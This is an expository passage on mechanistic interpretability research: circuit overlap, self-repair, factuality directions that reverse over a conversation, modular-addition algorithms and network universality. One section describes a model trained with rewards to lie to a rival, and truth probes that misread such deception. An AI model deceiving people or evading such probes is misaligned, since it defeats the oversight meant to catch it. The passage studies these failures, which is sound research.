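Small circuits can differ across templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's models with two programming tasks. In one, the model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and in the other, continue correctly after "else" or "elif" in Python. The researchers compared circuits that each contained about 5.2% of the edges.

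For the quotation marks, the average overlap between templates was 0.37 in a dense model and 0.31 in the sparse model closest to it in performance. For "else" and "elif" it was 0.39 in both. Random circuits of this size would overlap by only about 0.03, so the circuits for different templates do share many edges, but the overlap was no higher in the sparse model.

Making the sparse models even sparser increased the overlap between templates. From the least sparse model to the sparsest, it rose from 0.31 to 0.34 for quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 for "else" and "elif". But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, by about as much as the overlap between quotation mark templates. A model with fewer connections may have to use each one for more purposes, so the increase doesn't show that it has merged several procedures into one.

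The test may also understate how similar the necessary edges are. The quotation circuits in that matched pair had an unfaithfulness of about 0.003, which suggests that they included unnecessary edges. If those edges differed between templates, they would lower the overlap even if the necessary edges were the same. Comparing the smallest sufficient circuits would be more informative.

Results from sparse models also don't automatically apply to ordinary dense models, because sparse training favours compact circuits. To try to link the two, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between them. A circuit in the sparse model might then help explain the dense model, but researchers would still have to confirm the explanation by intervening on the dense model.

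### Self-repair

Even on a fixed prompt, an intervention can change which parts of a network produce its output. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads took over much of their function. Researchers call this self-repair.

Models also compensate for missing parts on tasks other than IOI. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a language model recalls facts. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and can teach it to tolerate their absence, so dropout can't explain the effect in this model.

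Self-repair makes the result of removing a part ambiguous. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's lead, and later heads add 2 more than usual when that head is missing. Removing the head then lowers the lead by only 1. A researcher looking only at that result would underestimate what the head normally contributes, and might leave it out of the circuit. To measure the normal contribution, researchers can hold the later components at their original activations while removing the head's output. The lead then falls by the full 3.

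Both measurements are correct. The fall of 3 is what the head contributes in an ordinary run, while the fall of 1 is the effect of deleting the head and letting the rest of the network respond. An engineer who wants to remove a harmful behaviour needs the second figure, because the behaviour may continue even after the parts that normally produce it are deleted.

Self-repair is compatible with a determinate mechanism. When a head is removed, the backup heads' weights stay the same, and their outputs change because their inputs do. However, a circuit that includes only the parts active in an ordinary run will give wrong predictions about what happens when one of those parts is removed.

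Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showed in 2024 that some of the compensation for a missing head comes from layer normalisation, a routine step in which the network rescales its activations to a standard size before producing an output. Removing a head's contribution often makes the total smaller, so the network scales up everything that remains. In their experiments, this restored up to 30% of a head's direct effect. The rescaling happens on every input, so calling it a backup mechanism would be misleading.

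Rushing and Nanda also found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. On some prompts, the later parts added more than the removed head had contributed. Researchers who rank heads by the effect of removing them could therefore get different circuits from different prompts, even if each head's direct contribution stayed the same.

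## Whether internal representations keep their meaning during a conversation

Researchers usually find a direction for "factual" using short prompts. If they then use it to monitor long conversations, they assume it still means "factual" many messages later. It may not, since even the circuit for one task can differ between sentence templates. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this assumption by following such a direction from turn to turn.

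### Fitting and scoring a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They collected yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and had a language model rewrite each one to have the opposite answer. This made "yes" correct as often as "no", so a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

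They gave Gemma each question with both possible answers and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum, to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. The weights define the direction.

To track the direction, they added questions at different points in a conversation and calculated a margin. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the classifier's score for answer *a* to question *q*, then

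margin = sum over all questions of [φ(*q*, factual answer) − φ(*q*, non-factual answer)].

Suppose the factual answers to two questions score 2 and 1, and the non-factual answers score −3 and −2. The margin is 5 + 3 = 8. If the factual answers later score −1 and 0 and the non-factual ones score 2 and 1, the margin is −3 − 1 = −4, and the classifier now gets both questions wrong. The negative margin means that the non-factual answers now score higher overall than the factual ones. Adding the same amount to every score couldn't cause this reversal, because it wouldn't change the margin.

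### The opposite-day control

The researchers first told Gemma it was opposite day and asked it to give the opposite of the real answer to every question. After two examples, the margin on questions held out from training became negative. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 11.8%. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, showed similar reversals.

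The direction may have tracked the answer that Gemma was supposed to give. With an empty prompt, this is also the factual answer, so the regression could not distinguish the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on questions from both settings, requiring it to separate factual from non-factual answers even when the prompt called for false ones.

### How the direction changed in conversation

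The more robust direction also reversed when the researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of each conversation became negative.

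Gemma's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, while it still got 95% of the general questions right. The chakra result is easier to interpret because people disagree about the factual answers to some questions about machine consciousness.

A conversation scripted by another model was enough to cause the reversal in Gemma. A similar conversation about consciousness, held with Gemma itself, had much the same result. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, the margin went back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras partly undid the reversal.

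Stories had a much weaker effect. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. This suggests that it matters whether the model appears to be making the claims itself. But the stories and conversations also differed in content and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling something as fiction.

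The evidence comes from only a few conversations. The reversal was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version showed little change. The main measurements were taken after the model had received an answer, so they can't show that the direction caused Gemma to choose it.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers fitted another direction just before the answer and pushed the activations along it. With an empty prompt, this made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, it made "yes" less likely, but after the consciousness conversation, the effect was roughly the same as with the empty prompt. The effect of an intervention can therefore reverse within a conversation, though it doesn't always.

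### Representations that follow a structure in the prompt

A prompt can also change how a model represents ordinary words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list made by stepping at random between neighbouring words. The model had to continue the list with a valid neighbour. To see whether its activations came to match the grid, the researchers measured

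*E* = sum over neighbouring words *i* and *j* of ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²,

where *h*ᵢ is the average activation for word *i*. This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbours have similar activations. It fell as the list grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed a recognisable grid.

The old meanings didn't always disappear. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions still showed the usual order, and the next two showed the scrambled ring. Llama could represent both orders at once and, with enough context, followed the new one.

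The model may not use the new geometry to choose its answers. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler explanation, that the model predicts a word that followed the current word earlier in the list. This always gives a valid neighbour, and a fixed circuit of induction heads can do it. Arditi reports that removing those heads made the model much worse at the task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) also treats forming a representation and using it as separate abilities, and tests models on tasks that require the learned structure after other text has intervened.

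In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) think both mechanisms operate. They mixed lists from a grid and a ring that used the same words, and found the two structures in separate directions in Llama's activations. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved the model's predictions towards the grid, while adding random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

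The patching evidence is weaker. Copying a late activation from a grid run into a ring run shifted Llama's predictions toward grid neighbours, including pairs that had never appeared together in the ring list. But the grid run also included a long list, so the copied activation might simply have contained a prediction that induction heads had already made from that list.

### The assumption of stationarity

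Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that standard sparse autoencoders don't account for how activations develop over a text. The training objective treats each token separately and applies the same sparsity penalty throughout. This amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and that the number of features needed stays about the same. The second assumption is a form of stationarity, meaning that the statistics don't depend on position.

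Real activations don't fit this assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them grows as a text continues. Activations from the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in the current token's activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that the signal along a feature's direction persists after the token that activated it.

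To account for this, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. In chat transcripts, the predictable part clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's, and did so better than standard sparse autoencoders. In Park and colleagues' task, the predictable part showed the shape of the graph. Replacing the final activation with the predictable part for another word changed the model's predictions as expected for four of nine words.

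These findings show that the statistics of activations change, but a direction can keep its meaning even when its typical values change. Similarly, temperatures in January differ from those in July and depend on the previous day's weather, yet 20°C means the same in both months. Lampinen and colleagues provide more direct evidence about meaning because they compare a direction with known answers.

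### Whether the direction ever meant "factual"

A direction can separate true from false answers perfectly without representing truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which a model had to tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the game requires, because the two are always the same in those conversations.

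Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case with a true bit of 1 above one with a true bit of 0, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. Measured against the required answer instead of the true bit, it scored 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit, so that information was still in the activations.

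The second probe had about twice as much training data, and it may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In the tests on this Gemma model, adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little evidence that the model used that direction. When Jayabahu applied a direction from this game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit, the score fell to 0.282, while a newly fitted probe reached 1.000. So even a direction that separates truth from the required answer in one setting may fail in another.

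A probe's accuracy also depends on which token's activations it reads. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe scored 0.63 on characters who deny facts, which is close to chance. Reading activations at the end of the turn instead of the end of the statement raised the score to 0.90. A version also trained on questions requiring opposite answers reached 0.98.

This makes it plausible that the direction Lampinen and colleagues identified never represented "factual" in general. Their opposite-day training ruled out one alternative, but the direction could still represent something else that agrees with the facts in both training settings.

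### Whether the meaning changes or the model tracks a role

One such alternative is "true according to the character who is speaking". On opposite day, the character knows the facts and says the opposite, so this direction would still separate facts from falsehoods. In the chakras conversation, the character seems to believe its claims, so the direction would reverse for chakras but not for sound in space. In an argument, the claims it marks as true would change with each speaker. Similarly, the word "here" always refers to the speaker's location, which differs from speaker to speaker.

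Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes related work arguing that models learn groups of truthful and untruthful personas from their training text. But nobody has identified the mechanism that would track the role in Gemma.

Another study gives a reason for doubt. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false claims the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, with false claims the figure would have rejected. Prompting changed what Llama said but barely changed a probe's truth scores for the claims the figure would have believed. The role had some effect, since those scores fell less than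 the scores for the claims the figure would have rejected.

The probe could detect larger changes, since fine-tuning that made Llama broadly misaligned moved some false claims 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly placed the claims in the user's message, but results were similar when they placed them in the model's own message. If Gemma's reversals come from a general role-tracking mechanism, it is unclear why Llama's representations changed so little, though perhaps Llama treated an openly assigned persona more like a story.

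Later layers may also use the same value differently as the conversation develops, which would be a real change in the direction's meaning. The best evidence for this is the reversed steering effect after the chakras conversation. However, that test used a different direction from the one in the main experiments, and the effect didn't reverse in the consciousness conversation.

Fixed weights are compatible with all these explanations because activations depend on the whole conversation. For example, let *t* be 1 for a factual answer and −1 for a non-factual one, and let *r* be 1 if the speaker accepts the facts on that topic and −1 if the speaker rejects them. Suppose the network always computes

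*s* = *r* × *t*.

If every training example has *r* = 1, then *s* equals *t*, and a researcher may conclude that *s* means "factual". When *r* becomes −1, *s* changes sign although the formula hasn't changed. If a later layer multiplies *s* by *r* again, raising *s* will also have opposite effects when *r* = 1 and when *r* = −1.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could construct conversations in which the facts, the required answer and the speaker's apparent beliefs vary independently. For example, the speaker could be a sincere believer in chakras, a sceptic pretending to believe in them or a sceptic playing opposite day. The researchers would then fit a new direction for factual answers on some topics and test it on later turns of conversations about other topics. If the new direction still identified factual answers where the original direction reversed, the original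 had probably been tracking something other than factuality.

Researchers would also have to intervene on the original direction at the answer itself and then ask the model whether that answer was correct. If the direction's meaning changes, the same intervention should make the model more likely to endorse the answer early in the conversation and less likely later. If the direction only carries different information at different times, the intervention should have the same effect throughout.

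To test for role-tracking, researchers could find activations that carry the speaker's role in one set of conversations and patch them into conversations on new topics, leaving the text unchanged. If a fixed mechanism tracks the role, the factuality scores should then match the patched-in role. Such a mechanism could also cause later layers to use the original direction differently, so this test and the previous one could both succeed. The direction's meaning would then change, but according to a rule that researchers could state in advance.

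## Whether separately trained networks share a mechanism

Researchers who find a mechanism in one network usually hope to learn something about other networks too. If a circuit exists only in GPT-2 small, a description of it could still be true, but researchers would have to start again with every new model.

What agreement between networks shows depends on how the networks differ. If two networks differ only in their random seed, a difference in mechanism shows that the architecture and data don't determine which mechanism training produces. Comparing saved copies from one training run shows whether a mechanism lasts as training continues. Comparisons between networks of different sizes, or with different training data, matter most to anyone hoping to apply a finding from a small model to a large one.

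Modular addition is a convenient test case because researchers can train hundreds of small networks on it and already understand the task completely.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied turned its two input numbers into angles on a circle and added the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the Clock and describes another, the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average usually lies inside the circle, like the toppings on a pizza.

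On a 12-hour clock where each hour is 30°, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their midpoint is at 210°, half as far from the centre as the numbers. Doubling 210° gives a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock, the right answer for 9 + 5. The midpoint for 8 + 6 is in the same direction but farther out. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is on the opposite side of the clock, at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on this line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on.

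This doesn't work for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The answer to 10 + 4 is 2 and the answer to 11 + 5 is 4, but both midpoints are at the centre. The scores for a possible answer *c* show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Pizza's extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the Pizza, the right answer scores 1 for 7 + 7, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4, while in the Clock it always scores 1.

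Zhong and colleagues used a clock with 59 hours. No two numbers on it are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers still get weak scores. The networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When the researchers reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

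The procedures also need different operations. The Clock has to multiply values from the two numbers, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from MLP neurons that replace negative numbers with zero. For example, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, so a few absolute values can approximately double an angle.

### Telling the two procedures apart

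Both kinds of network get every sum right, so Zhong and colleagues needed other ways to distinguish them. One is gradient symmetricity, which measures whether an answer's score responds in the same way to small changes in the representations of the two numbers. A Pizza network averages the two representations, which treats both numbers alike, so its gradient symmetricity should be close to 100%. In their main examples, it was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network.

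Their other measure, distance irrelevance, uses the score of the right answer:

*q* = (average spread of the score among pairs with the same *a* − *b*) / (spread of the score among all pairs)

In a Pizza, the distance between the two numbers largely determines the score, so *q* should be low. It was 0.17 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock.

The networks also differed in architecture. The Clock network was an ordinary transformer, while the attention heads in the Pizza network gave every token the same weight. When Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention, they found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as they increased the share of ordinary attention. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a larger share. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two procedures.

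These results show that the same data can lead to different procedures, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of random seeds, because the researchers mainly varied the architecture. The list of two procedures is also incomplete. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the others to later work.

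### A more abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and the numbers 10, 23, 36 and so on leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Between 0 and 90, only 10 is in both lists.

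The theorem gives no such shortcut for a 59-hour clock, because 59 is prime. But a network can use looser groups in the same way. On the 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the closest numbers to 2 are 1 and 3. With *k* = 5, where each hour is 150°, the closest are 7 and 9. If one neuron favours 1, 2 and 3 and another favours 2, 7 and 9, 2 is the only number both favour. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves of different frequencies.

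Some of this unity comes from the definition of an approximate coset, which is any run of neighbouring numbers on a circle, even one that covers the whole circle. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their main theorem. The more substantial finding is that neurons do respond in waves. When they replaced the responses of first-layer neurons with fitted waves, in networks of several architectures and depths, accuracy usually stayed the same.

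Their account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If *n* is the number of hours and a network picks *m* frequencies at random, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer leads every other answer by more than a share *δ* of the maximum score, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

For an even chance of a lead of one tenth, a clock with 59 hours needs four frequencies, and one with 5,900 hours needs only eight. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*. A lookup table gives no reason to expect this growth, so describing the networks by the abstract algorithm is more informative than saying that they add correctly. However, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings used about half as many frequencies as there are hours. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding layers or embeddings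 reduces the number so much.

### Whether the Clock exists

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), and claim that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to groups of MLP neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc. The Pizza predicts a disc because midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle, whereas in the Clock the points should lie on the circle itself.

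In networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their representations, the activations formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a projection of the torus, like the shadow of an object. They suggest universality might mean that networks learn the same shape or a projection of it.

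But a projection loses information. On the 12-hour clock, the torus keeps 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 apart, while the disc puts both at the centre. A network with a disc has to make up for this, so calling the disc and the torus versions of one shape leaves out a difference that affects the computation.

The evidence on Clock and Pizza networks is also mixed. Across hundreds of networks, the neurons' strongest responses fell in nearly the same positions with ordinary and uniform attention. But the two architectures differed widely in gradient symmetricity, with a statistical distance of 0.775, and less in distance irrelevance, with a distance of 0.208. Neither measure separated every network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that ordinary attention lets a few neurons respond to the sum of the two angles, as the Clock would require. They seem to be right that the original Clock network has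 a Pizza-like stage, but that doesn't make the two kinds of network the same throughout.

The networks with a torus have low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, so they look like Clocks by Zhong and colleagues' measures. The measures may therefore detect whether a network treats the two numbers separately, rather than whether it adds angles at a particular step.

### The same algorithm in different neurons

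Even when networks share an algorithm, they may spread it over very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks to add on a 31-hour clock, using different rules to adjust the weights. Every rule that led to good performance on new sums produced the same kind of wave-based computation. With a standard rule, the network used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. When the researchers gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, it used about 254.

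The number of neurons used varied little between random seeds when the training method stayed the same, so this part of the mechanism was reproducible under those conditions. Networks that used more neurons were more robust when the researchers deleted some at random, while networks that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle. A description of only the shared algorithm would miss these differences.

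### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Adding on a clock is a group operation, a kind of rule for combining two items. Rotations and shuffles can also be combined by group operations. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always gives one of those 120. Researchers have trained small networks to predict the combined shuffle.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks use representation theory, which replaces each item with a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining items. For a clock, the matrices are rotations and the procedure becomes the addition of angles. A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues could describe the whole family of circuits that networks learned, but each network learned an arbitrary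 selection from that family, in an arbitrary order. They called this mixed evidence for universality.

In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained similar networks differently, using cosets, which are sets of related shuffles. For example, the 24 of the 120 shuffles that put the ace on top form a coset. If one shuffle moves the ace to third place and the next moves the third card to the top, the combined shuffle puts the ace on top. With enough facts of this kind, a network can find the combined shuffle without general matrix multiplication. McCracken and colleagues say this refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal, but they also see the cosets as support for their own, broader version of universality.

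The two accounts partly overlap. One way to write a shuffle as a matrix is to put a 1 wherever a card moves from one place to another and a 0 everywhere else. Each entry then records whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset, and multiplying two such matrices combines facts like those about the ace. Much of the same evidence in a network's weights could therefore support either account. The accounts still differ on what the neurons compute, because a network could check a few cosets without carrying out the full multiplication.

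### Language models across training and scale

Training hundreds of large language models just to compare their circuits is impractical, but the Pythia models come with many copies saved during training. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues used these copies to follow circuits for several simple tasks, including indirect object identification and Greater-Than, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The abilities and the types of attention head behind them appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. As training continued, some heads lost their role and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

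This gives some reason to hope that findings from small models apply to larger ones. But all the Pythia models learned from the same text in the same order, so the study tests differences in size much better than differences in data. Tigges and colleagues also looked for types of head that researchers already knew, so they were more likely to find a familiar algorithm than a new one.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from these results that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description, because another neuron may do the job later in training or in another model. They want researchers to describe mechanisms at a level that doesn't change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly advise researchers to repeat an analysis under new conditions and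 choose another level if the first doesn't hold.

A stable level may not always exist. Biderman and colleagues note that even high-level mechanisms vary widely in some settings, and that models can come to rely on a mechanism less as they learn. For example, they use induction heads less for a task once they have memorised how to do it. Some structures are also left over from an earlier stage of training. Later work linked neurons that respond to only one class of image to early training and found that they can harm performance, though researchers had initially thought them promising. Finding such neurons in many networks would show only that the networks had gone through a similar early stage.

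### Whether large models converge

A broader claim about universality concerns representations rather than circuits. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that models trained on different data, even on images and text, represent the world more similarly as they improve. They compared which items each model places close together. If a vision model represents two photographs as similar, a language model should represent their captions as similar too. Agreement rose with the language models' ability, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would mean that the models' nearest neighbours always matched. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

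In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić criticized these measurements, arguing that common similarity scores tend to rise as models get wider or deeper, even when the models don't really become more similar. After they corrected for this, the convergence on measures of overall geometry largely disappeared, but there was still significant overlap in which items the models represented as neighbours. These results support a weaker version of the hypothesis.

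Simon and colleagues may be right to count common representations among the universal phenomena that make a theory of deep learning possible, but similar representations don't require similar mechanisms. Two models could both place "Paris" near "Rome" because the words appear in similar sentences, yet use different circuits to answer questions about capital cities. Similar representations therefore fit the statistical regularity account as well as the mechanism account.

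### Equal on the test data, different elsewhere

Training can also produce models that seem interchangeable until someone gives them unusual inputs. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification, meaning that the data and the usual tests leave several different models equally acceptable. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary photographs but varied much more on pixelated ones.

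D'Amour and colleagues compared outputs, so their results are direct evidence about seeds but not about mechanisms. The classifiers might have learned different procedures, or the same procedure with slightly different strengths. Biderman and colleagues describe later work that examined networks' internals. In one study, researchers trained hundreds of small models and found that differences in their attention patterns correlated with differences in how they handled unfamiliar inputs. A difference in mechanism can therefore matter in practice even when ordinary tests don't reveal it.

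### Whether abstraction finds a mechanism or says less

Any two networks will match if they are described vaguely enough. Every network that does modular addition correctly "gives the right sum", whatever its seed, size or architecture, but that description doesn't specify how the network computes the sum. If researchers choose the level of description after seeing what their networks have in common, they will always find something universal.

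An abstract description can still be informative if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. McCracken and colleagues' account does this by predicting how the number of frequencies grows with the size of the clock. But it doesn't predict which sums a network will get wrong if someone removes all but one of its circles. The description of the Pizza predicts that the mistakes will mostly involve numbers on nearly opposite sides of the remaining circle. The abstract algorithm omits this detail so that it can cover both procedures. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, as Alice's and Bob's were, and which is better depends on what the explanation should predict.

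In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross developed an account of networks that combine shuffles, drawing on both the matrices and the cosets. To measure how much the account captured, they turned it into a mathematical proof about each network's accuracy. An explanation that captures what a network does should make such a proof shorter than checking every pair of shuffles. Theirs was about three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained on shuffles of five items. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The new account was therefore more general than either earlier one and captured more of what each network does, but for more than half of the networks it still left out too much to guarantee 95% accuracy.

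## What an explanation of a trained model refers to

The claim that certain attention heads in GPT-2 small identify the indirect object has passed some tests and failed others. Together the heads reproduce most of the model's preference for the right name, but removing the three name mover heads has little effect because other heads take over. Whether that result counts against the claim depends on what the claim is about. It could be about a part of the network, a pattern in what the network does, a tool for predicting and controlling it, a range of possible circuits, or the training that produced the behaviour.

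### A part of the network

On the most literal view, an explanation describes something in the network that is there whether or not anyone looks for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network that handles new inputs well contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call the ideal statement of these computations the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the ur-explanation if its values for each step closely match the network's activations at each layer, which is a stricter test than comparing outputs.

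They also adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent something. For activations to represent that "John" is the repeated name, they must carry this information, the network must use it, and it must be possible to make them misrepresent it. For example, patching in activations from a sentence that repeats "Mary" could make the model treat "Mary" as the repeated name. The explanation is false if the heads reach the right answer by steps other than those it describes, however well the circuit reproduces the output.

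Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, according to which scientific theories predict so much so accurately that it would be a miracle if they weren't roughly true. Similarly, they argue, an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at each layer and passes Harding's conditions is probably close to the computation the network performs.

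This is a good reason to trust explanations that pass demanding tests, though the paper acknowledges that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak. It does little to show that there is only one explanation. In the XOR network, Alice's and Bob's accounts both predict their own variables without error because both are true. One could reply that each leaves something out and that the ur-explanation is the fuller account containing both. But the fuller account of that network is nearly a list of its neurons, and for a language model such an account might be too long to read.

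### A pattern that compresses

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) proposed a different standard for what is real. He was mainly concerned with beliefs and desires, but the standard applies to any data. As the website Geometry Matters explains it, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anybody can devise that description. By this standard, the presence of a pattern is a matter of degree. The site illustrates the standard with six increasingly noisy images, each 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The cleanest compresses to 1 kilobyte, the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58, and the noisiest doesn't compress at all.

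GPT-2 small's answers contain a strong pattern by this standard. Listing which of two names it preferred in each of 100,000 sentences takes 100,000 bits. The rule "it prefers the name that occurs once" is wrong for about 700 of them. Identifying each exception takes 17 bits, so the rule and its exceptions take about 12,000 bits plus a line of text. But this pattern involves only the answers. For a claim about attention heads, the data must also include what happens when researchers change those heads. The claim would fail if stating it and listing its exceptions took as much space as the data.

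A description can also match the statistics of some data without reproducing the data. *Brainchildren*, a Bactra Review piece on a collection of Dennett's essays, points out that randomness is easy to compress in this sense, because you can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. The description "GPT-2 small gets seven sentences in a thousand wrong" is just as short, but it doesn't help predict which seven, just as tossing one coin doesn't help predict how another will land.

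*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on an article about language models and linguistics, applies Dennett's idea to grammar. It holds that a linguistic theory can be real, in the sense of being explanatory, without corresponding to any circuit in a brain or a network. Two of the commentators, Nefdt and Ladyman, object that linguists look for simple patterns in a messy system, whereas in Dennett's best-known example, the Game of Life, simple rules for switching cells on and off produce complicated moving shapes. The paper replies that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief, yet beliefs are useful for predicting what people do.

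On this view, GPT-2 small could track indirect objects even if no fixed set of heads did the tracking. Many negative findings about circuits would then not count against the grammatical description, but defending the description this way means giving up the claim about heads.

The philosopher James McAllister raises the more general difficulty that data contain many patterns, so researchers need some way to tell which are evidence of a phenomenon. For example, the rules "it prefers the name that occurs once" and "it avoids the name in the repeated position" compress the same answers about equally well. Interventions on the heads favoured the rule about position by adding new data, but the larger dataset will also contain many patterns.

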